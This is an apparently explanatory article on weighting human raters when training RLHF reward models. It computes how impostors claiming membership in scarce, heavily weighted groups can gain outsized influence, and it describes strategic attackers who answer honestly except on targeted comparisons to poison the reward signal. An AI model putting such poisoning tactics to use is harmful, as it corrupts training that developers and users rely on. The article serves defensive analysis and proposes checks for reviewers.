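# Manipulation risks when a few heavily weighted raters shape a reward model

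## How ratings train a reward model, and why some raters are given more weight

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system. To train it, developers ask people to compare two answers to the same question and record which is better, and they adjust the model until the answer people preferred tends to get the higher score. Developers then use the scores to train a language model, a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

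The people who make the comparisons are raters, also called annotators or labelers. They are rarely representative of the public. If 1% of the raters come from a group that makes up 10% of the population, a developer can give their judgements more weight to compensate. But a large part of the training signal then comes from very few people, some of whom may have falsely claimed to belong to the group. How large a part depends on where the weight enters the training and how the developer calculates it.

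### From a comparison to a score

A preference label is a rater's record of which of two outputs is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset that pairs people's ratings of language models' answers with facts about the raters, such as age and religion. Someone asked the models who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, and the label records that choice but not how strong the preference was or the reasons for it.

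To get from labels to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ is then

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A score gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding five to every score changes none of these probabilities, and a reward score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

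Engineers usually start with a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. They do this by minimising a loss of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ per label, where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The adjustment to the scores is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so training changes the scores most where they predict a rater's choice badly.

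The formula has no term for who the rater is. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all raters share one underlying set of preferences. In practice, raters' preferences differ. When two groups disagree about a pair, the fitted gap is a compromise that depends on how much each group's labels count.

### Putting a weight on each rater

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, write down a training loss with a separate weight for every rater. They apply it to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. With the Bradley–Terry loss in place of theirs, it reads

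$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^{+}) - r_\theta(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^{-})\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters, and $w_i$ is the weight on rater $i$, who supplied $N_i$ labels. In that rater's $j$-th comparison, $x_{ij}$ is the prompt, $y_{ij}^{+}$ is the answer the rater preferred, and $y_{ij}^{-}$ is the other answer. The reward model is $r_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. Dividing by $N_i$ keeps a rater's influence from growing with the number of labels they supply. Dividing by the sum of the weights means only their ratios matter.

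Suppose 10 of 1,000 raters come from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. All 1,000 compare the same two answers. The ten prefer answer B, and the other 990 prefer answer A. With equal weights, the score gap that best fits these labels is $\log(990/10)$, or about 4.6 in favour of A. If the ten are weighted to count for a tenth of the total, the best-fitting gap falls to $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. A still scores higher, but by about half as much, so training pushes the language model towards A about half as strongly.

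### Why pools differ from the population, and how to compute weights

Developers hire raters through contractors and online platforms, so the pool depends on who signs up and passes the screening. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) collects what developers have published about their raters. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later ones. Of these, 53% lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. The raters for Anthropic's early assistant, also from 2022, all lived in the United States. About 68% were white, and more than 70% had a degree. Neither pool closely resembled the adult population of any country.

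*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow choice of respondents biases the result. There is some sign that finished reward models match some groups' opinions better than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put American opinion-survey questions to seven open reward models and compared their scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models varied a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups by closeness of match was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The study did not trace this pattern to the raters, and the underlying pretrained language models could also have produced it.

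Survey statisticians have a standard repair, post-stratification. They sort respondents into groups, or strata, and give each person the weight

$$w = \frac{P}{S},$$

where $P$ is the group's share of the population and $S$ its share of the sample. In the pool of 1,000, the ten raters each get $0.10/0.01 = 10$. The remaining 990 each get $0.90/0.99$, about 0.91. Ten people now hold a tenth of the total weight, and each of them counts for eleven of the others.

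Post-stratification requires the population share of every group it uses. These shares are easy to find for one attribute, but combining age, region, education and religion multiplies the number of groups. Some groups contain no raters, and official statistics may give no figure for others. Raking avoids this problem by using only the population totals for each attribute. It adjusts the raters' weights to match one attribute's totals at a time, and repeats the process until the weights match them all.

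Suppose there are 100 raters: 50 young and urban, 10 young and rural, 30 older and urban, and 10 older and rural. The population is 40% young and 70% urban. The first step multiplies young raters' weights by 40/60 and older raters' weights by 60/40, which corrects the age split but leaves the urban share at 78%. The second step lowers urban raters' weights and raises rural raters' weights to reach 70% and 30%, which pushes the young share slightly below 40%. Repeating both steps once or twice removes nearly all of the remaining error. The weights settle at about 0.61 for young urban raters, 0.95 for young rural, 1.32 for older urban and 2.05 for older rural. Older rural raters have the highest weight because both adjustments raise it. Each attribute a developer adds multiplies the weights again, so a rater from an underrepresented group on four attributes can end up with a very large weight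 even if each adjustment is modest.

Neither method can check its central assumption that the group's members in the pool would answer like those outside it. Weighting also can't recover a preference that raters had no chance to express in the comparisons. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that when a language model generated four candidate answers in the usual way, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. A prompt asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. A rater with traditional values who sees four secular answers has to pick a secular one, and a weight of ten makes that choice count ten times.

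### Quotas and oversampling

Weighting keeps every rater and changes how much each counts. A quota instead fixes how many people from each group may take part. To make the ten raters a tenth of an equally weighted panel, a developer could keep 90 of the other 990 and discard the remaining 900 people's labels. Recruiting is more expensive, but it requires no weighting and discards no labels. Adding a hundred raters from the group would bring it to 110 out of 1,100. Recruiting is also the only one of the three remedies that spreads the group's tenth over more people.

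In surveys, oversampling means deliberately recruiting more of a group than its share of the population, to learn its views precisely. If a group made up 10% of the population but 200 of 1,000 raters, post-stratification would give each of those raters a weight of 0.5. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for copying existing examples from a scarce class, which adds no people and amounts to giving those examples more weight.

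Sana and colleagues used the same data to compare weighting raters with selecting them by quota. They started with 1,394 PRISM raters and set separate quotas for each of seven attributes to match US adults. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members, and an algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies drew one such panel at random. The weighted version kept all 1,394 raters and gave each a weight equal to their chance of being drawn. The researchers then trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters with DPO. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on.

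For the largest model, the weighted version beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons (95% interval 50.6 to 53.4), and the quota panel beat the unweighted one in 61.8%. The gain from weighting is real but small, and the panel's larger gain is harder to explain. The paper proves that the weighted loss equals the average of the panel loss over all the panels the lottery could draw, so better demographic balance can hardly account for the whole difference. Luck may have contributed, since the researchers drew only one panel. The training schedule may have contributed too, because it ran the equivalent of about twenty passes over the panel's smaller dataset, compared with two over the full one. But when the researchers shortened the panel's training, its lead shrank only modestly.

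### PAIR, a worked procedure

The most explicit recipe for carrying survey weights into training data comes from Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. It recommends four steps:

1. Use social-science research to find the characteristics that affect both who becomes a rater and how raters judge.
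2. Collect those characteristics from the raters, and the matching population figures from a census or a good survey.
3. Calculate weights that bring the raters into line with the population.
4. Use the weights in training.

In the last step, PAIR copies labels instead of changing the loss. It multiplies all the weights by a convenient constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and repeats each rater's labels that many times. In the pool of 1,000, multiplying by 1.1 turns the weights into 1 and 11, so every label from the ten raters would appear eleven times.

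Eckman and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulation, using classifiers that detect offensive language and hate speech rather than reward models. They began with 3,000 tweets, each with real yes-or-no judgements from many people, and imagined a population split evenly between two types. They lowered type A's probability of finding a tweet offensive, and raised type B's, by a set amount between 5 and 30 percentage points. The representative dataset had six simulated judgements of each type per tweet. One unbalanced dataset had six of type A and three of type B, and another had nine and three. To apply PAIR, they copied every type B judgement in the six-and-three dataset once.

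The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset. They mainly measured error as the average distance between the probability the classifier gave and the share of people who had flagged the tweet. For offensive language, PAIR kept this error close to that of the representative dataset however much the two types disagreed, while the error from the unbalanced datasets grew with the disagreement. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question barely differed between datasets, so a team that checks only accuracy could miss the problem.

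On hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, PAIR did not improve results on the full set of tweets, and the representative dataset did worse than the others over part of the range. On the 360 tweets that divided the original raters most evenly, PAIR again looked about as good as the representative dataset.

The simulation favours the method because its raters disagree only because of group membership, all of them are honest, and the largest weight is 2. Eckman and colleagues warn that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen characteristics correlate with the judgements, and that raters sometimes give false information about themselves. The experiment does not test what happens when such a rater's labels are copied eleven times.

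### When representativeness matters

Whether a rater pool should match the population depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they supply information the designers lack. Under *authority*, they have some right to settle the matter, much like a small legislature drawn from the public.

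Under extension, raters are meant to reproduce what the designers think, so a rater who disagrees with the designers is just less accurate. This gives no reason to weight raters by group. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, since OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) openly describes the model as aligned to the preferences of its labelers and researchers, and does not claim that either group is the right source of preferences.

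Whether to weight raters by demographics depends on the question they are answering. If the question is factual, such as whether a medication dose is correct, expertise matters, and giving someone's answer ten times the weight because of their age or religion would mostly add noise. Diversity can still help, because people in different situations notice different harms, but this requires a wide range of raters, not exact proportions. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the ratings are meant to estimate the distribution of views in that community, so raters should represent it proportionally.

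Selection matters most when raters are treated as having the authority to decide a question. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a position on a politically contested issue. Raters can claim that authority only because they were a random or representative selection of the public. If ten people from a scarce group volunteered, weighting can correct the group's share of the ratings, but it can't change how those ten were selected, so a few heavily weighted raters are a weak basis for the claim.

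So a developer has reason to weight labels on offensiveness or political controversy but little reason to weight labels on dosage, even when the same people supply both. Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate kinds of judgement. As quality control, removing raters who disagree with the designers makes sense under extension, but when the ratings are meant to represent a population, it can remove the people the weights are meant to amplify.

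### What developers have documented

On the public record, weighting preference labels by the rater's group has been proposed and tested in academic work, but it is not a documented industrial practice. Chalkidis examined the published documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and reports no case of it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, explicitly treats all comparisons as "binary and of equal weight". Developers have adjusted the influence of labels for other purposes. Anthropic rebalanced helpfulness data against harmlessness data, and Meta trained Llama 2's reward model to produce a wider score gap where raters had expressed a stronger preference.

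The best-documented effort by a large company to get a representative pool of raters relied on selection. For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues gathered 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries, then built subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Each rater cost $28 to $90 an hour, and the balanced subsets included 2,215 raters in all, leaving out more than a third of the original pool.

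The lack of documented weighting is weak evidence about current systems, because most of the detail that Chalkidis found comes from reports published in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI gave no further information on how it chose its raters for GPT-4 and its successors, and Meta didn't publish the number or demographics of Llama 2's raters. A developer could be weighting raters by group today without any public document showing it.

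## Calculating how much influence each rater holds

A rater's influence is how much a result would change if someone removed or altered that rater's labels. Measuring it exactly means retraining the model. A rater's share of the total weight is much easier to calculate, and in a simple weighted vote it limits their influence. Someone who holds 1% of the weight can move the result by at most one percentage point. A reviewer needs only the list of weights, so they can calculate each rater's share before any training.

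In the pool of 1,000, the ten raters each have a weight of 10 and the other 990 each have a weight of 0.909, for a total of 1,000. Each of the ten holds 1% of the total weight, and every other rater holds 0.091%. With equal weights, each rater would hold 0.1%.

### What effective sample size measures

Survey statisticians usually summarise unequal weights with the effective sample size, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision as the weighted ones. Suppose the raters answer independently and their answers all have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the weighted average is then $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. For $n_{\text{eff}}$ equally weighted people, it would be $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

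$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{10 \times 10^2 + 990 \times 0.909^2} \approx 550.$$

The design effect is the actual number of raters divided by the effective number, here 1.82. Weighting has raised the variance by 82% and widened the margin of error by 35%.

You can't tell from either figure who holds the influence. The effective sample size would also be 550 if 500 raters had a weight of 1.90 and the other 500 had 0.10, but nobody would hold more than 0.19% of the total weight. It would be 550 again if one rater had a weight of 29.6 and the other 999 had 0.97, and that rater would hold 3%. The formula uses only weights, so the result would be the same even if all ten raters in the example were lying about who they are.

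The figure of 550 is also a poor measure of how well the pool captures the group's own views, since those views come from only ten people. Even honest panels of that size are unreliable. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from representative samples and let each panel choose its favourite language model. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population as a whole rated lower.

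### How much weight impostors can take

Let $\pi$ be the group's share of the population, $m$ the number of genuine members among the raters, and $k$ the number of impostors. The developer can't tell them apart, so the group appears to have $m + k$ raters. In a pool of $n$ raters, each of them gets the weight $\pi n/(m+k)$. All the weights sum to $n$, so each person in the group holds $\pi/(m+k)$ of the total, and the impostors together hold

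$$\frac{\pi k}{m + k}.$$

The impostors' share does not depend on the overall size of the pool. Recruiting another 10,000 raters from the majority would not reduce it, but recruiting ten more genuine members would.

The table adds impostors to the original 1,000 raters, ten of whom are genuine members of the group.

| Impostors | Their share of all weight | Their share had they joined the majority | Their share of the group's weight | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
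|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 550 |
| 1 | 0.91% | 0.09% | 9% | 9.1 | 579 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.27% | 23% | 7.7 | 630 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.90% | 50% | 5.1 | 759 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 91% | 1.0 | 1,100 |

Three impostors hold 2.3% of all weight, more than eight times what they would have held if they had claimed to belong to the majority. Each additional impostor adds less weight than the one before, and because $k/(m+k)$ is always below one, their combined share stays below $\pi$, here 10%. Post-stratification fixes the group's total weight, so impostors can take weight only from its genuine members. It does not limit their share within the group, where ten impostors would hold half the weight. A campaign that places impostors in several groups faces a separate limit in each, and its total share can approach the sum of those limits.

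The last two columns improve as more impostors join. With a hundred impostors, the group appears to supply exactly a tenth of the raters, every weight is 1, and the effective sample size equals the full 1,100. A reviewer who checked only the weights would think the pool was perfectly representative, even though 91% of the group's supposed members are fake.

The effect of 2.3% of the weight on the scores depends on how divided the raters are. Suppose the genuine members of the group all prefer answer A and the three impostors choose B. If the weighted vote would otherwise be 51% to 49% for A, the impostors change it to 48.7% to 51.3%. B then ranks higher, but the best-fitting score gap only moves from 0.04 in favour of A to 0.05 in favour of B. If the vote would otherwise be 99% for A, A still ranks higher, but the gap falls from 4.6 to 3.4. So when everyone judges the same comparisons, three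 impostors can reverse only close results, though they can noticeably reduce the score gap in a near-unanimous one.

### Concentration within one comparison

Developers seldom ask a thousand people to judge the same two answers. Suppose three raters judge a comparison, and one of them is among the ten. That rater holds

$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.909 + 0.909} \approx 85\%$$

of the comparison's weight. If the other two prefer A and the heavily weighted rater prefers B, the labels on this comparison alone imply a score gap of 1.7 in favour of B. Without weights, they would imply 0.7 in favour of A. It would take eleven ordinary raters to cancel out the one.

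If the developer assigns three raters to each comparison at random, about 3% of comparisons include one of the ten heavily weighted raters. Those comparisons carry about 12% of the training weight. The group's tenth of the influence therefore comes from near-complete control over that 3% of comparisons.

PRISM is an extreme case. Its participants wrote their own prompts and rated replies from up to four models, so a single rater holds all the weight in each comparison. Other people's judgements can counter that rater's only through how the reward model generalises from one prompt to another.

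### When other prompts dilute a rater's influence

A reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so a label on one comparison also changes the scores of similar answers to similar prompts, as do other people's labels on those prompts. If a heavily weighted rater prefers rambling replies to cooking questions, hundreds of labels from people who prefer short ones will mostly cancel the effect. On questions that many people label, a rater's influence should be close to their share of the total weight.

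Dilution fails when few other people have judged anything similar, which is most likely for prompts about the group itself, such as its religious practices or the words outsiders use for it. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 raters judge answers about the group's religion, and six of them are among the ten heavily weighted raters. Because the 10% ceiling applies only to the dataset as a whole, those six hold 73% of the weight on this topic, or about 12% each. Two impostors among them would hold 2% of the weight in the whole dataset but 24% on this topic.

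Kirk and colleagues measured how strongly participants' identities were associated with their choice of topic in PRISM. After controlling for conversation type, they found that 11% of the associations they tested were statistically significant. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections more than younger people did. But 84% of small clusters of very similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. One cluster, on whether God exists, had seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

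This suggests that dilution is common, but it is less reassuring for a very scarce group. If a group supplies 1% of the raters, a random cluster of 14 people will usually include none of its members, so a cluster with one or none can still match random sampling. The measure also ignores raters' weights. In a cluster of 14 that looks well mixed, one person with a weight of 10 would hold about 43% of the total weight if the other 13 each had a weight of 1.

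### The USC/Los Angeles Times poll

The best-known case of one heavily weighted person comes from the 2016 Daybreak poll, run by the University of Southern California (USC) and the Los Angeles Times. The poll followed more than 3,000 people through the US presidential campaign and asked about 400 of them each day how likely they were to vote and for whom. It published the results as a seven-day average, and was the only major survey to show Donald Trump consistently ahead of Hillary Clinton.

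The Daybreak pollsters set the weights by raking the sample to match 39 categories, covering race, sex by education, sex by age, household size by income, and how people said they had voted in 2012 (Meijer, 2016, *Weighting the Daybreak Poll*). They set no upper limit on the weights, accepting larger random errors in return for less bias.

Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, quotes the New York Times reporter Nate Cohn on a poll in which one panelist sometimes had up to 30 times the weight of the average respondent. The panelist was a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Trump, and he fell into several scarce categories at once. He alone was enough to lift Trump's support among black voters into double digits, and Cohn called him a surprisingly big part of the reason for Trump's lead in the poll.

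Nobody suggested that the man was dishonest, and his effect on the national result was modest. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, replied that leaving him out would move the estimate of the popular vote by less than one percent. A weight of 30 among about 2,800 respondents is a little over 1% of the total, roughly the share each of the ten raters holds in the main example. Removing a committed Trump supporter with that share would lower Trump's figure by about 0.6 points and raise Clinton's by about 0.5, a similarly small change of about one point in the margin. Kapteyn put the confidence interval for black voters, a group with far fewer people to share the weight, at some 30 percentage points.

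The newspaper replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* that weighting was only part of the explanation. It said the man's effect was "often less than a point" and noted that another young black man in the panel, also heavily weighted, strongly supported Clinton. Removing the adjustment for how people had voted in 2012 generally shifted the result by one or two points and changed which candidate led in three of the 14 weeks.

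The final forecast had Trump winning by three points, but he lost the popular vote by two. *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll ‘did a great job. Shocking...’* (2017), another Los Angeles Times article, reports the pollsters' explanation. They had drawn equally from all ZIP codes and so recruited too many rural voters, because rural ZIP codes have fewer residents. None of the 39 categories corrected for that. With the right urban and rural shares, Clinton was narrowly ahead in the data.

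That diagnosis is uncertain. *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll* (Wang, 2016) describes how the economist Ernie Tedeschi reweighted the responses with census figures and also got a result closer to the polling averages. Interviewed for Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll*, Tedeschi admitted that after the election anyone can find weights that give the right answer. According to the same article, he dropped the 2012 vote and made several other changes but left the heaviest weights uncapped, so neither correction depended on reducing the man's weight. The man accounts for at most about one point of a five-point error.

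The poll is only an analogy for a reward model, and in one respect a favourable one, because thousands of people answered the same question, which diluted the man's answer about as much as possible. The poll's result for black voters is closer to a reward model's scores on a topic that few raters have judged.

### Influence without explicit weights

A developer can concentrate influence without calculating a representativeness weight, for instance by giving every group equal weight. This can be done by averaging the loss within each group and then across groups, or by filling each training batch with equal numbers of labels from each group. With two groups, the ten raters would hold half the total influence, or 5% each, and each would count as much as 99 of the others. The effective sample size would be about 40.

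A rater's influence also depends on how many labels they supply. If the loss counts every label separately and one of the ten supplies five times as many labels as each other rater, that person's share rises from 1% to 4.8%. Sana and colleagues prevent this by averaging per rater. This is important in their data because one prompt with four scored replies can yield six comparisons.

Their training code also divides the loss in each batch by that batch's total weight, which has the opposite effect. If a batch contained a single comparison, its weight would cancel out, and a rater with a weight of 10 would count the same as anyone else. With 32 random comparisons per batch, the ten raters in the main example would supply about 8% of the training signal on average, not 10%. But a batch that included one of their labels would get 26% of its signal from that label. The nominal weights therefore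 only approximate the weights the model receives in training.

The largest concentrations can come from methods designed to protect minorities. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of whichever group the model currently fits worst. Their algorithm draws a label at random and multiplies its effect by

$$\alpha_g \frac{N}{N_g},$$

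where $N$ is the total number of labels, $N_g$ is the number from the rater's group, and $\alpha_g$ is the group's current priority. The priorities of all groups sum to one, and a group's priority rises as its losses accumulate. If every rater in the main example supplies equally many labels, $N/N_g$ is 100 for the small group. At equal priorities, each of its labels counts 50 times. If its priority rises to 0.8, the ten raters hold 80% of the influence.

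Under this method, the impostors' share becomes $\alpha_g k/(m+k)$, and the group's share of the population no longer limits it. Impostors who answer carelessly could even raise the group's priority. A model can't predict random labels, so its average loss on them stays at 0.69 or above unless it memorises them, and a group full of random answers would always look badly served. The method offers some protection by adding the group's identity to the prompt, which lets the model learn different answers for different groups. Ramesh and colleagues did not test the method with impostors, but they warn that focusing on the worst case can reduce average performance.

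In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the same principle to reward models. They motivate it with an experiment in which they trained a single reward model on two groups of simulated raters with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, the model's accuracy for it fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

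Their method sorts raters into clusters by their labels and trains a separate reward model for each cluster. At each step of training the language model, it finds the cluster whose reward is currently lowest, regardless of its size, and trains towards that cluster's reward alone. If the ten raters formed that cluster, their labels would determine the whole direction of the step, and each would hold about a tenth of the influence over it.

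Raters are sorted into clusters only by their labels, so an impostor could not join a cluster just by claiming a false identity. Several impostors who labelled consistently could still join a cluster or form their own. The choice of the worst-off cluster is also somewhat fragile. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so unless the developer puts the models on a common scale, a cluster can appear worst off merely because its model gives lower scores overall.

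*MPO* (2025) links this objective to ordinary weighting. Choosing the weights that minimise a weighted sum of the groups' rewards puts all the weight on the group with the lowest reward, which gives the same objective as MaxMin-RLHF. The optimisation therefore sets the weights and may change them at every step, so a developer can find out who held the influence only by recording which group received the weight at each step.

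Raters may also have an incentive to exploit such methods. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting preferences. They prove a stronger result for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that fits a reward function for each rater and aims to maximise the average. In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, even when every rater has equal weight. This worst-case result does not cover MaxMin-RLHF or a single reward model trained on everyone's labels.

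### Figures a reviewer should ask for

Four figures reveal most of this concentration, and a developer who records raters' identities and topics can produce them in an afternoon.

1. **The largest weight**, both relative to the average and as a share of the total. In the main example it is 10, or 1%. For methods without explicit weights, the developer should calculate the equivalent from the training code and log how it changes. Some designs have a built-in limit. Sana and colleagues weight each rater by the probability of joining a panel of 145, and since no probability exceeds one, no rater can hold more than 1/145 of the weight, about 0.7%.
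2. **The weight held by the top ten raters.** It is 10% in the main example and would be 1% with equal weights. This separates the example from the other two pools with an effective sample size of 550, where the top ten hold 1.9% and 3.8%.
3. **The number of genuine raters in each group**, meaning those whose membership the developer has checked, listed beside the number who claim it. This is the $m$ in the impostor formula, and the weights give no clue to it. If a group has 20 claimed members and the developer has verified only ten, impostors could hold up to half its voice.
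4. **The number of raters per group on each topic**, with their share of the topic's weight. The count should be of people, since 500 labels from two raters are still the judgement of two people. Topics that concern the group directly deserve the closest look.

The developer should give these figures to reviewers without publishing profiles of the most heavily weighted raters. Raters with rarer combinations of attributes tend to have higher weights and are also easier to identify. Jill Darling, survey director of the USC panel, told Data Skeptic that the team feared the 19-year-old would recognise himself in the New York Times article, which gave his age, race, sex, state and voting preference.

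## Why false respondents gather in hard-to-reach groups

Impostors' share of a group's weight depends on how many of its apparent members are genuine, which can't be worked out from the weights. Survey researchers have the best evidence on this because they can sometimes compare people's answers with official figures or a random sample of the population. They have repeatedly found false answers concentrated among people who claim to belong to hard-to-recruit groups. Arithmetic explains part of this, and money probably explains much of the rest. Surveys are only an analogy for preference labelling, though, and are a better guide to who gets into a pool of raters than to how those people label.

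### The arithmetic of rare groups

In the pool of 1,000 raters, ten belong to the scarce group. If 1% of the other 990 also say they belong, they add about ten false members, so about half the apparent group is false. This can happen without anyone targeting the group, because a few people may misread the question or click the wrong box. Errors in the other direction don't offset this, because a 1% error rate among the ten real members would remove only 0.1 members on average.

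Let $p$ be the group's true share of the pool and $\varepsilon$ the proportion of outsiders who claim to belong. If every genuine member answers correctly, the false share of the apparent group is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-p)}{p + \varepsilon(1-p)}.$$

| Group's true share of the pool | False share if 0.1% of outsiders claim membership | If 1% do | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
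| 10% | 0.9% | 8% | 31% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 98% |

By the impostor-share formula, ten false members hold as much weight as the ten genuine ones.

Political scientists have argued over a case of this kind. In 2008, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a US survey, had about 30,000 respondents, of whom 339 said they were not citizens. Jesse Richman and colleagues used the answers of those 339 to estimate how many non-citizens vote in US elections. In 2015, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner replied in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* that even a very low error rate can mislead researchers about so small a group. If one citizen in a thousand ticked the wrong box, about 30 of the 339 would really be citizens. If 70% of those 30 had voted, 6% of the apparent non-citizens would be voters even if no real non-citizen had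 voted.

Some people took the survey twice, which allowed a check on their answers. *Trump wants to investigate purported mass voter fraud*, by the same three authors, reports that none of the 85 people who said they were non-citizens in both 2010 and 2012 had voted, and concludes that the best estimate is zero. Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2016) dispute this in *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking*, saying that several ways of allowing for response error, including repeated questions, still leave significant evidence of non-citizen voting. Zero out of 85 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, so the check can't rule out some voting. But it does show that it is unsafe to take a small group's apparent behaviour at face value.

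### Four motives

Honest mistakes alone would put many outsiders in rare groups. People also have reasons to lie about belonging, and those reasons affect how they answer once they are counted as members.

Most of the documented cases involve people who want the payment. Anyone can join an online opt-in survey panel, and each completed questionnaire earns a small reward, so people earn more by completing more of them. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* uses "bogus respondents" for people who make no effort to answer truthfully and try to finish quickly without being disqualified. Surveys often begin with screening questions that turn away anyone outside the target group. Someone who claims to be young, Hispanic or a patient with an uncommon disease can get into surveys that reject most people. The scarcity that gives a group a high representativeness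 weight therefore also makes it worthwhile to claim membership falsely. These respondents gain nothing from the weight itself and need not know that it exists.

Education researchers use the term "mischievous responders" for people who lie on surveys for amusement, typically teenagers who fill in a school survey with jokes. A rare identity appeals to them because it is unusual, and they may also give outlandish answers about their behaviour. This does more damage than random error because it creates a false link between the identity and the behaviour. Courtney Kennedy, who directed survey research at Pew, gave a 2022 lecture called *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, which includes trolling among the known sources of false data.

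Other people do belong to the group, and would pass an identity check, but exaggerate their views. Pew Research Center (2024) notes that people asked very sensitive questions may take offence or give "expressive answers" that don't reflect their actual opinions. A rater who knows that her group is scarce and that her labels count ten times has a further reason to exaggerate. She can give the lowest possible score to an answer she only mildly dislikes or, if the developer asks only which answer is better, let one issue decide every comparison.

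Attackers want a particular result, such as a reward model that favours a product or a political position. Heavily weighted groups attract them because an attacker posing as a member needs far fewer accounts to get that result. Unlike someone who wants quick money, an attacker also has reason to answer honestly on most comparisons and dishonestly only on those that affect the result.

### Pew's tests of opt-in respondents

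Pew's researchers have done much of the research on where bogus respondents appear. In 2021 they ran six surveys of about 5,000 people each, three using opt-in panels and three using panels recruited from random samples of home addresses. All six included 27 questions with reliable benchmark figures, and the researchers weighted every sample on 12 variables.

Kennedy reports that the opt-in panels' estimates for young adults and for Hispanic adults missed the benchmarks by more than ten percentage points on average, nearly twice their error for the population as a whole. The random-address panels were about equally accurate for every group.

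Kennedy considers two explanations. Opt-in panels might attract unusual but honest members of these groups, and better statistical modelling could then correct the error. Or the respondents might be lying about themselves, in which case no model that relies on their stated age and ethnicity can repair the data. To test this, she checks whether the answers are believable. About 4% of adults aged 18 to 34 have served in the military, as have about 4% of Hispanic adults. In the opt-in samples, 27% of the young respondents and 29% of the Hispanic respondents said they had served. The figures from the random-address panels were also too high, but only 7% and 9%.

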